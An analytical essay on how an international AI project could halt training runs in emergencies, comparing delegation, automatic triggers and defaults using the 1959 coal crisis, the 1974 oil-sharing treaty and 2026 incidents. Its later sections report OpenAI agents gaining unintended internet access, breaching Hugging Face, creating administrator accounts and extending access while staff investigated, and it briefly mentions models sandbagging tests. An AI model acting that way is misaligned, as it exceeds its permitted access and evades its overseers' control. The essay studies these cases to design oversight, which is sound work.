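The European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded by treaty in 1951, had an unusually strong executive, the High Authority. According to PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, it had nine members, none with an interest in the coal or steel business. Because the High Authority could decide quickly, a proposal posted on an internet forum in 2026 takes it as the model for a body that would control most of the world's advanced AI chips. As a check, the proposal would let a minority of the member states, perhaps 30 per cent, switch the chips off.

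The High Authority did much less well in an emergency. By 1959 Europe had far more coal than it could sell, and the High Authority wanted to limit how much each company could produce. *The ECSC in difficulties*, published by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, explains that this required the approval of the Council of Ministers. The High Authority sent the ministers its plan on 11 May and they rejected it on 14 May, according to a CVCE chronology. After that, the High Authority could only issue recommendations.

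Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan, according to a press report reproduced by CVCE (1997), though Luxembourg decided only after repeated requests from the chairman, the French minister Jean-Marcel Jeanneney. He told reporters that most of the ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected things to improve soon. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported more selfish reasons. West Germany preferred tariffs on imported coal, Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal, and the French thought the quotas would export unemployment to France.

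The ministers rejected the plan after only three days because their countries' interests conflicted, so a faster procedure would not have saved it. If the treaty had let the High Authority impose quotas first and seek the ministers' approval afterwards, it could have acted on 11 May. The plan might still have failed, because the French hinted that they would not obey, and the High Authority ran no mines and depended on governments and companies to follow its orders. The head of a joint laboratory would be in a stronger position, at least for orders about the laboratory's own machines. An executive that had to stop runs in national laboratories would face much the same problem as the High Authority.

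The coal treaty contained another emergency power, which let the executive respond if its policies threatened a member state with "fundamental and persistent disturbances". In *Niederrheinische Bergwerks Aktiengesellschaft v High Authority* (1961), the Court of Justice described this power as exceptional and subject to the court's review. A court could be a useful check on the head of an AI project because it would not depend on the members agreeing. It would probably be too slow to lift a three-day halt, but it could rule on whether the executive had used the power too broadly and so discourage the executive from doing so again.

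### What a day's delay costs

A simple calculation with illustrative figures can help to show when acting first is worth the risk of acting wrongly. Suppose the monitoring staff raise an alarm, and a council would need 24 hours to stop the run, while the executive would need one hour. If the alarm is genuine, the harm becomes irreversible after 48 hours on average. The exact time follows an exponential distribution, so as long as the harm is still reversible, the chance of it becoming irreversible in the next hour is always the same.

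The chance that a response after *t* hours comes too late is then 1 − e^(−*t*/48). This is 39 per cent for the council and 2 per cent for the executive, so delegation prevents a catastrophe in about 37 per cent of real crises.

But most alarms are false. If 5 per cent are real, and delegation prevents a catastrophe in 37 per cent of those, it prevents one in about 1.9 per cent of all alarms (0.05 × 0.37). The executive will also stop some runs that a council, with a day to investigate, would have allowed to continue. Delegation is worthwhile if the loss from these extra stoppages, averaged over all alarms, is below about 1.9 per cent of the loss from a catastrophe.

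Delegation easily passes this test for a training run. At an assumed €3 per GPU hour, stopping all of EFAI's planned computing for a day would cost about €0.8 million. Even if the executive stopped the laboratory for a day on every false alarm and the council never did, delegation would be worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about €42 million. If the executive instead withdrew a deployed model, and each mistake cost €1 billion in failed services, the catastrophe would have to cost more than about €51 billion. The power might still be justified, but members would want to be more careful about when the executive could use it.

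The answer depends heavily on how fast crises develop:

| Average time before harm is irreversible | Council too late (24 hours) | Executive too late (1 hour) | Delegation pays if the added cost per alarm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Almost 100% | 86% | 0.7% of the loss |
| 6 hours | 98% | 15% | 4.1% |
| 48 hours | 39% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 30 days | 3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Delegation is most valuable when a crisis lasts several hours. If it lasts minutes, both the council and the executive will usually be too late, and only an automatic response could be fast enough. If it lasts weeks, the council usually has time to decide itself.

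The comparison also changes if the council prepares by appointing standing delegates, who in the invented example could stop a run three hours after the alarm. With harm irreversible after 48 hours on average, they would be too late in 6 per cent of real crises, and letting the executive act first would save only 0.2 per cent of the loss per alarm. That would still cover the cost of a one-day pause in training if a catastrophe would cost more than about €390 million. To cover the cost of withdrawing a deployed model, the catastrophe would have to cost about €475 billion. If a project has good standing delegates, the case for letting the executive pause training is therefore strong, but the case for letting it withdraw a model that the public relies on is much weaker.

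The calculation assumes that the executive and the council both recognise a real crisis, although OpenAI's leaders misjudged theirs. It also relies on a guess that 5 per cent of alarms are real. If only one in a thousand were real, the break-even cost in the main example would fall from 1.9 per cent of the loss to 0.04 per cent.

### Why releases are different

A mistaken decision to release a model can itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose a report warns that a rival is about to launch an AI-driven cyberattack, and the project could prevent it by quickly deploying its own untested model. If the other figures stay the same, acting 23 hours earlier prevents a catastrophe in 1.9 per cent of alarms. In the 95 per cent of cases where the report is wrong, the executive has deployed an untested model needlessly. If doing so has more than about a 2 per cent chance of causing an equally large catastrophe,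 delegation does more harm than good. Nobody could establish within an hour that the risk was below 2 per cent.

Later approval also gives little protection. If the council votes against the release the next day, the model will already have been released and the council can only assign blame.

The executive has almost no reason to act before the council when the decision is whether to restart a run. Waiting another day loses a day of computing, but usually nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, so the council can take that day to decide.

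### The terms of a delegation

Any treaty that authorises the executive to act first must specify what triggers the power, what it covers, how long a measure lasts, what happens when it expires, and who can revoke it. The existing texts differ widely on these points.

| Term | Emergency change of limits (Scher and colleagues) | Pause order (Scher and colleagues) | Challenge inspection (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
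|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Director-General thinks that inaction is a security risk | Monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour | A member state makes a valid request |
| Scope | Training limits, cluster size and research boundaries, apparently in either direction | One run or a class of runs | One site |
| Duration | 30 days | Until the technical body considers the run safe | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
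| At expiry | The change lapses unless the council approves it | No expiry date | The inspectors report and the council reviews the case |
| Who can revoke | Unclear for the first 30 days; then any member | Apparently any member | Three-quarters of the council, within the first 12 hours |

A laboratory can accept a fairly loose *trigger* for short halts, such as a written statement from the duty officer that a model has done something it was not supposed to be able to do, because a strict list would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. Longer or more expensive measures need a stricter trigger, ideally with confirmation from somebody outside the executive's chain of command.

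The *scope* should name the acts the executive may take, such as pausing a run, cutting a network connection or locking accounts. It should also protect the members from the executive. For example, if the director-general can lock accounts after a suspected theft, the treaty could require that officials from at least two member states keep access to the logs throughout.

A good *duration* gives the council enough time to meet and little more. The ordinary council in the invented example needed about 37 hours, so 72 hours would leave a margin. The thirty days in Scher and colleagues' draft would be too long for a laboratory whose other work continued. In the fast scenario that Davidson considers 40 per cent likely, about nine months' worth of progress could happen in thirty days.

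*Expiry* is the hardest term to get right. If the run restarts automatically after 72 hours, a government that wants the run to continue only has to delay the vote. If restarting takes consensus, a single veto can make the halt permanent. One compromise would let a third of the votes extend the halt once, for a week, and require an outside safety team to approve the restart after that. If the team refused, the council would decide by its normal majority.

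Finally, the members need to be able to *revoke* both an emergency measure and the authority to impose it. Cancelling a halt early should be difficult, perhaps requiring three-quarters of the council as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because an unnecessary halt does limited harm and soon ends. Withdrawing the executive's emergency authority, or dismissing the person who holds it, should take only a simple majority. If either required consensus, one government that liked how the director-general used the authority could block the change even if all the others wanted it.

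## Fixing the response in advance by rule

Even if the members draft a delegation carefully, someone still has to decide, when an alarm comes, whether it justifies using the delegated power. The members could make that decision in advance by writing a rule into the treaty. For example, they could require any test to stop for 24 hours if the model opens a connection outside the laboratory. Monitoring software could stop the test, and the duty officer would call the governments only to report it.

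### Why members might prefer a rule

Fixing the response in advance is attractive because it saves time. If harm becomes irreversible after 30 minutes on average, an executive who needs an hour is too late in 86 per cent of real crises, while an automatic stop that takes one minute would be too late in about 3 per cent. NATO agrees its rules for missile defence beforehand for the same reason.

A rule also avoids some of the conflicts of interest that make urgent votes difficult. When the High Authority asked for coal quotas in 1959, every minister already knew what their own country would lose. Governments that set a threshold years ahead don't know which government's preferred project it will stop, so they have less reason to bargain over it.

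Finally, a rule gives the executive less discretion to abuse. Under the emergency clause in Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General judges whether inaction is a security risk, and others can argue about that judgement indefinitely. If the treaty names a measurable event instead, members can check the logs to see whether it happened.

### Triggers and defaults

A *trigger* sets off a stated response when a measurement crosses a threshold. A *default* stops work at a set point unless somebody affirmatively approves going further. They have opposite effects when evidence is missing:

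| Situation | Under a trigger | Under a default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the test | Work continues | Work stops |
| The test result is unclear | Work continues | Work stops |
| The council cannot agree | An automatic stop stands until it expires | Work stays stopped |
| Trouble starts between two checkpoints | Work stops, if a monitor detects the trouble | Work continues to the next checkpoint |

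Petropoulos and colleagues would put the governance triggers for their European laboratory in a Responsible Governance Plan. The triggers could bring in wider security clearances or more centralised control, measures the laboratory might otherwise have to invent "under tremendous pressure". A separate Safety and Security Framework would tighten the standards for releasing and guarding models. For example, if a model became good enough at synthetic biology, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely. Petropoulos and colleagues do not describe a threshold that would stop a training run.

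The passages on who approves the governance plan also conflict. One gives the member governments the final say, while another requires the executive director's approval too. The governments would do better to decide alone, since a director with a veto could block new checks on his or her own power.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, written for a possible US government project, proposes a set of "tripwire capabilities". If an AI system reached one, development or deployment would halt by default until staff had effective safeguards in place. Staff would have to report that a system was approaching a tripwire well before it got there, so the leaders would have some warning.

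The paper also sets checkpoints at which work would stop by default. These come before training, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gets new permissions or more computing power. At each, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. A supermajority of the project's board would then have to approve the next step.

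Miotti gives the main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers in this way. Company policies that rely on testing for dangerous capabilities treat a model as safe until somebody shows otherwise, and by then the model already has the capability. He would require evidence of safety before certain experiments begin and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the international project. Developers can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, but they can only measure a model's capabilities once it exists.

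A strict default might stop the project for years. *Safety Features* concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Some governments would welcome a long pause, but others would refuse to join, especially if a rival outside the treaty was still training models.

For a joint project, defaults seem best suited to releases and restarts, which can usually wait for approval. Triggers are more useful during a run, when a problem may appear long before the next checkpoint.

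### Agreements kept in a drawer

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid progress on international rules only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging. They want governments to negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements now. These would settle the main obligations and how to enforce them, but leave some parts adjustable. They would also include *red lines*, or unacceptable risks, and crossing one would activate a protocol such as a duty to report the threat.

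Their example of success is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it, so once they were ready, they could agree on a text relatively quickly. Their cautionary example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments argued about where the virus came from, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and countries mostly improvised.

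A finished draft saves negotiating time, but governments still have to adopt it, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that adoption depends on political will at the time. Kigali is therefore weak evidence that a finished draft would be enough in a crisis that lasts hours. For a crisis that short, members would need to ratify the rule beforehand.

Chatham House, which published the paper, also recommends national emergency powers that activate automatically under stated conditions, subject to court review. Governments could then demand data quickly and restrict an AI company's operations temporarily. Such powers could help a joint project whose members train models in national data centres, because the executive would need the host government's help to stop a training run.

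### The oil-sharing scheme of 1974

The fullest precedent for an automatic international response concerns oil. During the crisis of 1973–74, the industrial countries could respond together only if every member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed, so a single opponent could prevent any response. In November 1974 sixteen governments concluded a treaty that created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and fixed in advance what each would do in the next shortage. The text, in Tractatenblad's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975), sets three thresholds:

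| Shortage | Response |
|---|---|
| The group loses at least 7 per cent of its normal supply | Each member cuts consumption by 7 per cent, and members share the available oil |
| The group loses at least 12 per cent | Each member cuts consumption by 10 per cent, and members share the available oil |
| One member's loss would cut its consumption by more than 7 per cent | That member absorbs the first 7 per cent, and the others cover the rest |

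The treaty also contains the formula for sharing, so members do not have to negotiate the amounts during a crisis. Suppose ten equal members each use 100 units of oil a day, and an embargo cuts the supply of two of them by 60 units each. The group has lost 12 per cent of its supply, so every member must reduce its use to 90. Each takes 2 units from its emergency reserves and is entitled to 88 from current supplies. The two embargoed members have only 40 each, so they each receive another 48, and the other eight give up 12 each.

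The scheme starts when the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, finds that a shortage has reached a threshold or can reasonably be expected to. A committee of government officials meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports within another 48. The Governing Board, on which the member governments sit, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to vote. If it does nothing, the measures are confirmed and members have 15 days to carry them out.

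Stopping the measures requires about three-quarters of the members, with at least 60 per cent of the votes, according to the IEA's official history. Among the original sixteen members, that means roughly twelve governments, so five could keep the measures in force. If the board votes to stop them, it can later reverse that decision by a simple majority.

The treaty also guards against a secretariat that is too timid. Any member can request a finding, and if the secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the committee and then to the board. The board can start the measures by simple majority.

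An AI laboratory could copy much of this but would have to reverse the order of review and action. Under the oil treaty, the governments review the finding before anybody acts, which can delay action by up to 24 days, according to the IEA's history. A laboratory would want to stop the run as soon as its monitoring team made a finding, and let the council review the stop afterwards.

The oil treaty's way of ending an emergency would suit an AI project less well. When the secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the threshold, the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them. Oil supplies can recover, but a model that has shown a dangerous capability will probably still have it the next day. Restarting should therefore require somebody's approval, even if the stop was automatic.

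### Why the scheme did not start in 1979

In 1979 the revolution in Iran cut the country's oil exports, and prices more than doubled over the next two years. But other producers pumped more, and the group's overall shortage stayed below 7 per cent. The treaty's threshold was based on lost supply, not prices, so a shock that badly damaged the members' economies did not cross it.

Members drew on stocks and restrained demand but did not activate the sharing scheme. In 1980 ministers agreed that countries in particular difficulty could let their reserves fall below the required 90 days of imports. Yet the group's total stocks rose from 113 days of imports in July 1979 to 138 a year later, according to IEA figures. Falling imports would also raise this measure, but the increase suggests that many buyers were adding to their stocks during a shortage, which would have pushed prices up further.

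In June 1980 the agency's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to the members to clarify when the secretariat should make a finding. His letter included wars, embargoes and major natural disasters, but excluded strikes, normal market fluctuations and shortages that would soon end. The secretariat therefore had to judge the cause and likely length of a shortage as well as its size.

In 1984 the members added a more flexible system for releasing stocks early, including in smaller disruptions, and they used a response of this type in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Price rises still do not trigger a response, because they can have other causes, according to a US Department of Energy description of the agency's flexible arrangements (2013). AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, writes that the Governing Board decides on further stock releases and when to end a collective action.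 The members had never activated the original sharing scheme by the mid-1990s, when the IEA published its history.

So the members agreed to an automatic rule but relied on discretion in practice. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to manage AI crises by rule alone. But the treaty had also made governments build up reserves, collect data and prepare plans to cut consumption, which they could use in the flexible system. The treaty's benefits seem to have come mostly from this preparation. We don't know whether governments would have given up oil when the formula required it. During the Kuwait crisis, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse.

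### Cases that nobody listed

The most common objection to rules is that the people who write them choose the wrong thing to measure, as the 1979 crisis illustrates. Choosing the right measure is harder for AI, since developers often discover what a model can do long after releasing it. Miotti points out that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or of the situations in which they would matter.

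How many crises the rule must recognise to be worthwhile depends on how often the executive would act in time without it. If harm becomes irreversible after 30 minutes on average, the executive acts in time in only 14 per cent of real crises, so an automatic stop would do better even if it recognised one crisis in six. If harm takes 48 hours on average, the executive acts in time in 98 per cent of cases, and the rule would have to recognise nearly every crisis to do as well.

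The members could make some stops automatic and let people order others. *Safety Features* would let even a junior member of the technical staff halt a training run, through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model and so cannot be manipulated by it. The paper compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

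The oil treaty is weaker in a crisis that nobody foresaw. The board can adopt emergency measures that the treaty does not list, but only unanimously, which restores the veto that the founders wanted to avoid.

### Who certifies the measurement?

Even a numerical threshold requires judgement. The IEA's secretariat could work out normal supplies from past consumption, but to calculate whether the shortage had reached 7 per cent, it also had to rely on a supply forecast and estimate how much oil the world had lost. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found data errors and misleading figures for emergency stocks, and thought these raised serious questions about whether the scheme would work.

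An AI model may also deliberately perform badly on tests. Tests can come too late as well, because a model could cross a threshold well before the next round. *Safety Features* reports that in 2025 OpenAI tested its models after every doubling of *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. At those intervals, a hundredfold increase would include six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

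It therefore makes sense to base automatic stops on simple events where possible, such as an unauthorised network connection or an attempt to copy model weights. At OpenAI, a rule that stopped any test after unintended internet access could have ended the evaluations in late May, about seven weeks before the company began stopping them. The rule would still have required somebody to report the access or software to detect it.

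Applying the rule would still require some judgement, which the members could leave to people with little to gain from the result. The IEA's founders gave this task to the secretariat because they regarded its staff as politically neutral. An AI project could give it to an outside safety institute, and could treat a missing test as a failed one.

### Avoiding a costly rule

A rule that is burdensome to follow gives everyone a reason to avoid triggering it. Staff may explain away a bad reading, and governments may set the threshold so high that nothing reaches it. Companies have written exceptions into their policies. According to *Safety Features*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

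False alarms add to the temptation. If a laboratory had ten automatic monitors, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, it would have to stop about five times a year. Five full-day stops would cost EFAI about €4 million at €3 per GPU hour. A wealthy project could afford this, but managers under pressure to finish a model might still switch off the most sensitive monitors.

The best remedy is probably to keep the automatic response mild, because staff will report a bad reading more readily if it leads to a one-day pause than if it cancels a model. The treaty could also require a large majority to raise a threshold, forbid changes while an alarm is active, and let any member demand a finding, as the oil treaty does.

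The oil treaty also weakens the incentive to cheat. When the IEA calculates how much oil a member should receive, it assumes that the member has cut its consumption as required, so a government that has not made the cut gets no extra oil. An AI project could similarly withhold its newest models from a member that refused to stop a run on its own territory, although this would deter only members that needed the models.

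### Rehearsing the stop

Drills can show whether a rule works before anybody depends on it. In the drills Miotti proposes, regulators would also check that they can reach AI developers and the companies that supply computing power. *Safety Features* suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. The State Department practises with simulated messages, which it aims to deliver in under ten minutes.

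The IEA tested its sharing scheme too, and according to its history, the tests helped strengthen members' plans to cut consumption. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises for the officials who would make decisions in a crisis. These could include a minister whom nobody can reach, or an ambiguous reading so that officials have to judge whether the alarm is genuine, which is the hardest part.

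An AI laboratory could go further and stop a real run without warning. Halting all of EFAI's planned computing for an hour would cost about €34,000, so a monthly drill would cost roughly €410,000 a year. The engineers would find out whether the switch worked, and governments would get used to runs stopping without their permission. But a drill could not show whether governments would accept a stop that lasted for months and let a rival overtake them.

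## How much time an AI crisis would allow

The crisis lengths used so far, from 30 minutes to 30 days, were invented, and they largely determine who should decide. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about emergency powers because they expect crises of different lengths.

Estimates of the time available may refer either to the whole takeoff or to a single incident, such as an intrusion or a theft of model weights, from its start until nobody can reverse the harm. A takeoff lasting a year could contain many incidents that each last a few hours, so a council might keep up with the takeoff but still respond too late to every incident.

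### How long a takeoff might last

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a self-improving AI would reach superintelligence within weeks of passing a critical point. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points out that such views assume AI can keep improving itself without quickly diminishing returns.

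The pace of AI progress depends heavily on how much harder each generation is to build than the last. Suppose that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and that the first takes 100 days to build the second. If every generation is equally hard to build, the next takes 50 days, the one after that 25, and the total never exceeds 200 days, however many generations follow. If each generation is twice as hard to build as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every generation takes 100 days.

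*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a longer process, in which AI that can replace human researchers compresses decades of progress into years or months. Its central claim is that a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years. Research effort worldwide currently grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power in the largest AI training runs has been rising about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these multiply the work that AI can do about fortyfold a year. The forecast assumes that this growth stays rapid until AI does as much research as people do, and that more research then brings faster progress.

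Davidson's fast scenario, a four-month burst of progress at about nine times the recent pace, concerns AI alone.

The next table compares these lengths with the response times in the invented example: 37 hours and 10 minutes for the ordinary council, 3 hours and 40 minutes for standing delegates, and 1 hour and 40 minutes for the executive.

| Length of takeoff | Share that passes during one response by the ordinary council | By standing delegates | By the executive |
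|---|---|---|---|
| One day | All of it | 15% | 7% |
| One week | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| Four months | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| One year | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

If a takeoff lasts only minutes, hours or days, as in Bostrom's fast scenario, an ordinary council would be too slow to help, and even standing delegates could make only a few decisions. If it lasts months, the council could make dozens, so the length of the takeoff alone gives little reason to take decisions away from it.

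A council would find urgent decisions harder in a faster crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

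Institutions also have fixed timetables that don't shorten when events speed up. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If progress were ten times faster than usual, five months' worth of ordinary progress would happen during a 15-day notice period. Treaty drafters can at least avoid this problem easily, by allowing notice periods to be waived in an emergency.

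### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

Luuk, who works for Pfizer, doubts the fastest estimates because new technology has to be tested. He argues that a more intelligent system can choose better experiments but cannot make cells grow faster. In his model, a system tests one idea at a time. It picks the best available idea with probability *β* and otherwise chooses at random. If a share *r* of the available ideas would work, the chance that its next test succeeds is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

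If one idea in ten would work, a system with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests and one with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent, so the better system makes discoveries almost five times as fast. Its advantage grows if good ideas are rarer, but it can never be more than nine times as fast, because nine is the ratio of the two values of *β*. Even a perfect system needs one test for each discovery. If a test takes a month, ten discoveries that depend on one another take at least ten months.

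In Luuk's simulations, a system that always chose the best idea needed about 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster. He concedes that this makes the argument weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital. Big training runs are also slow experiments, but a system that improves mainly by rewriting software might not have to wait for many of them. The argument is therefore evidence against a takeoff within hours that depends on inventing new physical technology, but much weaker evidence against a software takeoff over a few months.

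Expecting a slow takeoff is no reason to expect single incidents to unfold slowly. Luuk himself describes two routes to catastrophe that need no slow experiments. In one, the AI only has to gain control of something that already exists and could cause a disaster. In the other, everything the AI needs is digital. Breaking into a company's servers, for example, requires no new science.

### How long people took to respond in 2026

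The break-in at Hugging Face provides some real dates to compare with the invented ones. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of them to the minute. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, for an independent analysis. It asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account is the main source for what it did after that.

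The table also includes a US government decision in June that led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to switch off two new models.

| Alarm | Response | Time taken | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an OpenAI team notices unintended internet access | OpenAI lets the work continue | 54 days until it begins stopping runs | Reporting the problem to people who understood it |
| 11 June: Amazon warns US officials about Anthropic's Fable 5 | 12 June: the government restricts the model | About a day | Deciding |
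| 27 June: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 22 days until OpenAI begins stopping runs | Deciding, because staff misjudged the danger |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | It takes the affected service offline, and resumes tests on 7 July | Less than a day to take the service offline | Understanding the wider problem |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 20 July: OpenAI connects it with its own models | Four days | Reporting between companies |
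| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | 17:37 UTC: OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Apparently investigating |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The ordinary council in the invented example could have completed its procedure nine times in those two weeks. But nobody would have called a meeting, because the staff closest to the evidence saw no emergency. Giving the head of the company more power would not have helped either, though an automatic stop probably would have.

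OpenAI reacted faster on 5 July, but it may have recovered too quickly. It had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and the models were back on the internet a little over two days later. A longer pause would have been useful only if someone had used it to find out what the models had been doing.

The first breach of Hugging Face's systems came on 11 July, about 76 hours after the models regained internet access. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In the invented example, the executive stops the run one hour after an alert, standing delegates take three hours, and the ordinary council takes 36 and a half. If the warning had come only a little over 24 hours before the breach, the ordinary council would have acted too late, while the executive or standing delegates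 would have acted in time. This is the incident's best evidence for acting faster than an ordinary council, though it supports standing delegates as much as an executive. It also depends on an estimate that OpenAI made with hindsight, and on staff taking the alert more seriously than they took the one on 27 June.

When the alert came on 19 July, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days, but the models were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems and continued while staff investigated. OpenAI's report does not separate the time staff spent investigating from the time they spent deciding, but it records that they stopped the tests shortly after looking into the alert. An ordinary council that started work at 12:03 would have stopped the tests in the first hour of 21 July. An automatic stop could have saved most of the five and a half hours. OpenAI is now building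 a system that ends a test if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

Carrying out the decision took much longer than the ten minutes in the invented example. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the family of models involved by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the intrusion. It then found another version of that model, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the first stop. Some of these steps may have been new decisions, but staff had missed the last version. An international project with data centres in several countries could have the same problem. For a quick vote to achieve much, the project would need a current list of every copy of its models and the means to stop them all.

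### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It did so without knowing who the attacker was. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI had records of some of the same activity but had not recognised what they meant.

OpenAI dates its first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, a day later than Willison's timeline does. It wrote as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials during its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced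 its models' role the next day, five days after the original disclosure.

Each company had only half of the evidence, so a faster council or a stronger executive at OpenAI would have done little to shorten those four days. For governments in the same position, a telephone line between leaders would help only if somebody already suspected that the two halves were connected. Technical staff would also need to exchange details, such as which accounts an attacker had used, to find the connection themselves.

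### A government that decided in a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the researchers' finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. He spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

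Senior officials then met to decide the government's response. They contacted Anthropic at about noon on 12 June, according to a person close to the company cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

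The government issued the order about a day after Jassy's warning and a little over five hours after first contacting the company. It acted faster than the ordinary council in the invented example, even though withdrawing a deployed model is among the most expensive halting decisions.

A council would struggle to act as fast as the United States did in June. The American officials all served one president, could use existing export controls, and did not need the agreement of the foreign governments whose citizens lost access. A dozen governments could each deliberate for a day at the same time, but they would then have to reconcile their answers, and under consensus they would have to wait for the slowest. A council that one government controls, as in MacAskill's scheme, could halt a run about as fast as the United States acted.

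The two sides disagree about whether this fast decision was a good one. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with the company's position said the company got only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But an unnamed official said the National Security Agency had examined Amazon's findings and considered them good evidence of a serious weakness. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. If the government was wrong, a few more hours of discussion might have spared Anthropic's customers a long interruption.

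The information may also have reached the government partly by luck. According to Nolan, Jassy happened to be on a call that officials had scheduled for something else, although Politico reported that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. An international project could give outside testers a formal way to warn the council, so that reporting a serious finding did not depend on a chance call with officials.

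Restoring the models took far longer than withdrawing them. On 26 June, Reuters reported that some trusted American organisations would regain access to Mythos 5 two days later (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases.

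A short emergency halt would not have covered those 18 days. A 72-hour halt would have expired on 15 June, and a further week's extension would have ended on 22 June, eight days before the government and Anthropic had finished. A treaty with short halts therefore needs an arrangement for cases where the review takes longer.

### Making time by stopping

On 12 June officials had to decide whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave available that evening. Once Anthropic had disabled it, they had two and a half weeks to decide on what terms it could return. A halt generally leaves time for the council to make the harder decision about what to do next. The decision to halt is urgent, but it needs only enough evidence to justify a pause.

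A halt gives the council more time only if it contains the danger. After OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. If somebody has stolen a model's weights, stopping the original does not stop the thief's copy. And if the emergency is a rival's sudden advance, a pause makes the project's position worse. In these cases the council may have to make several urgent decisions in a row, and an executive that could only order a pause would soon need the council's help.

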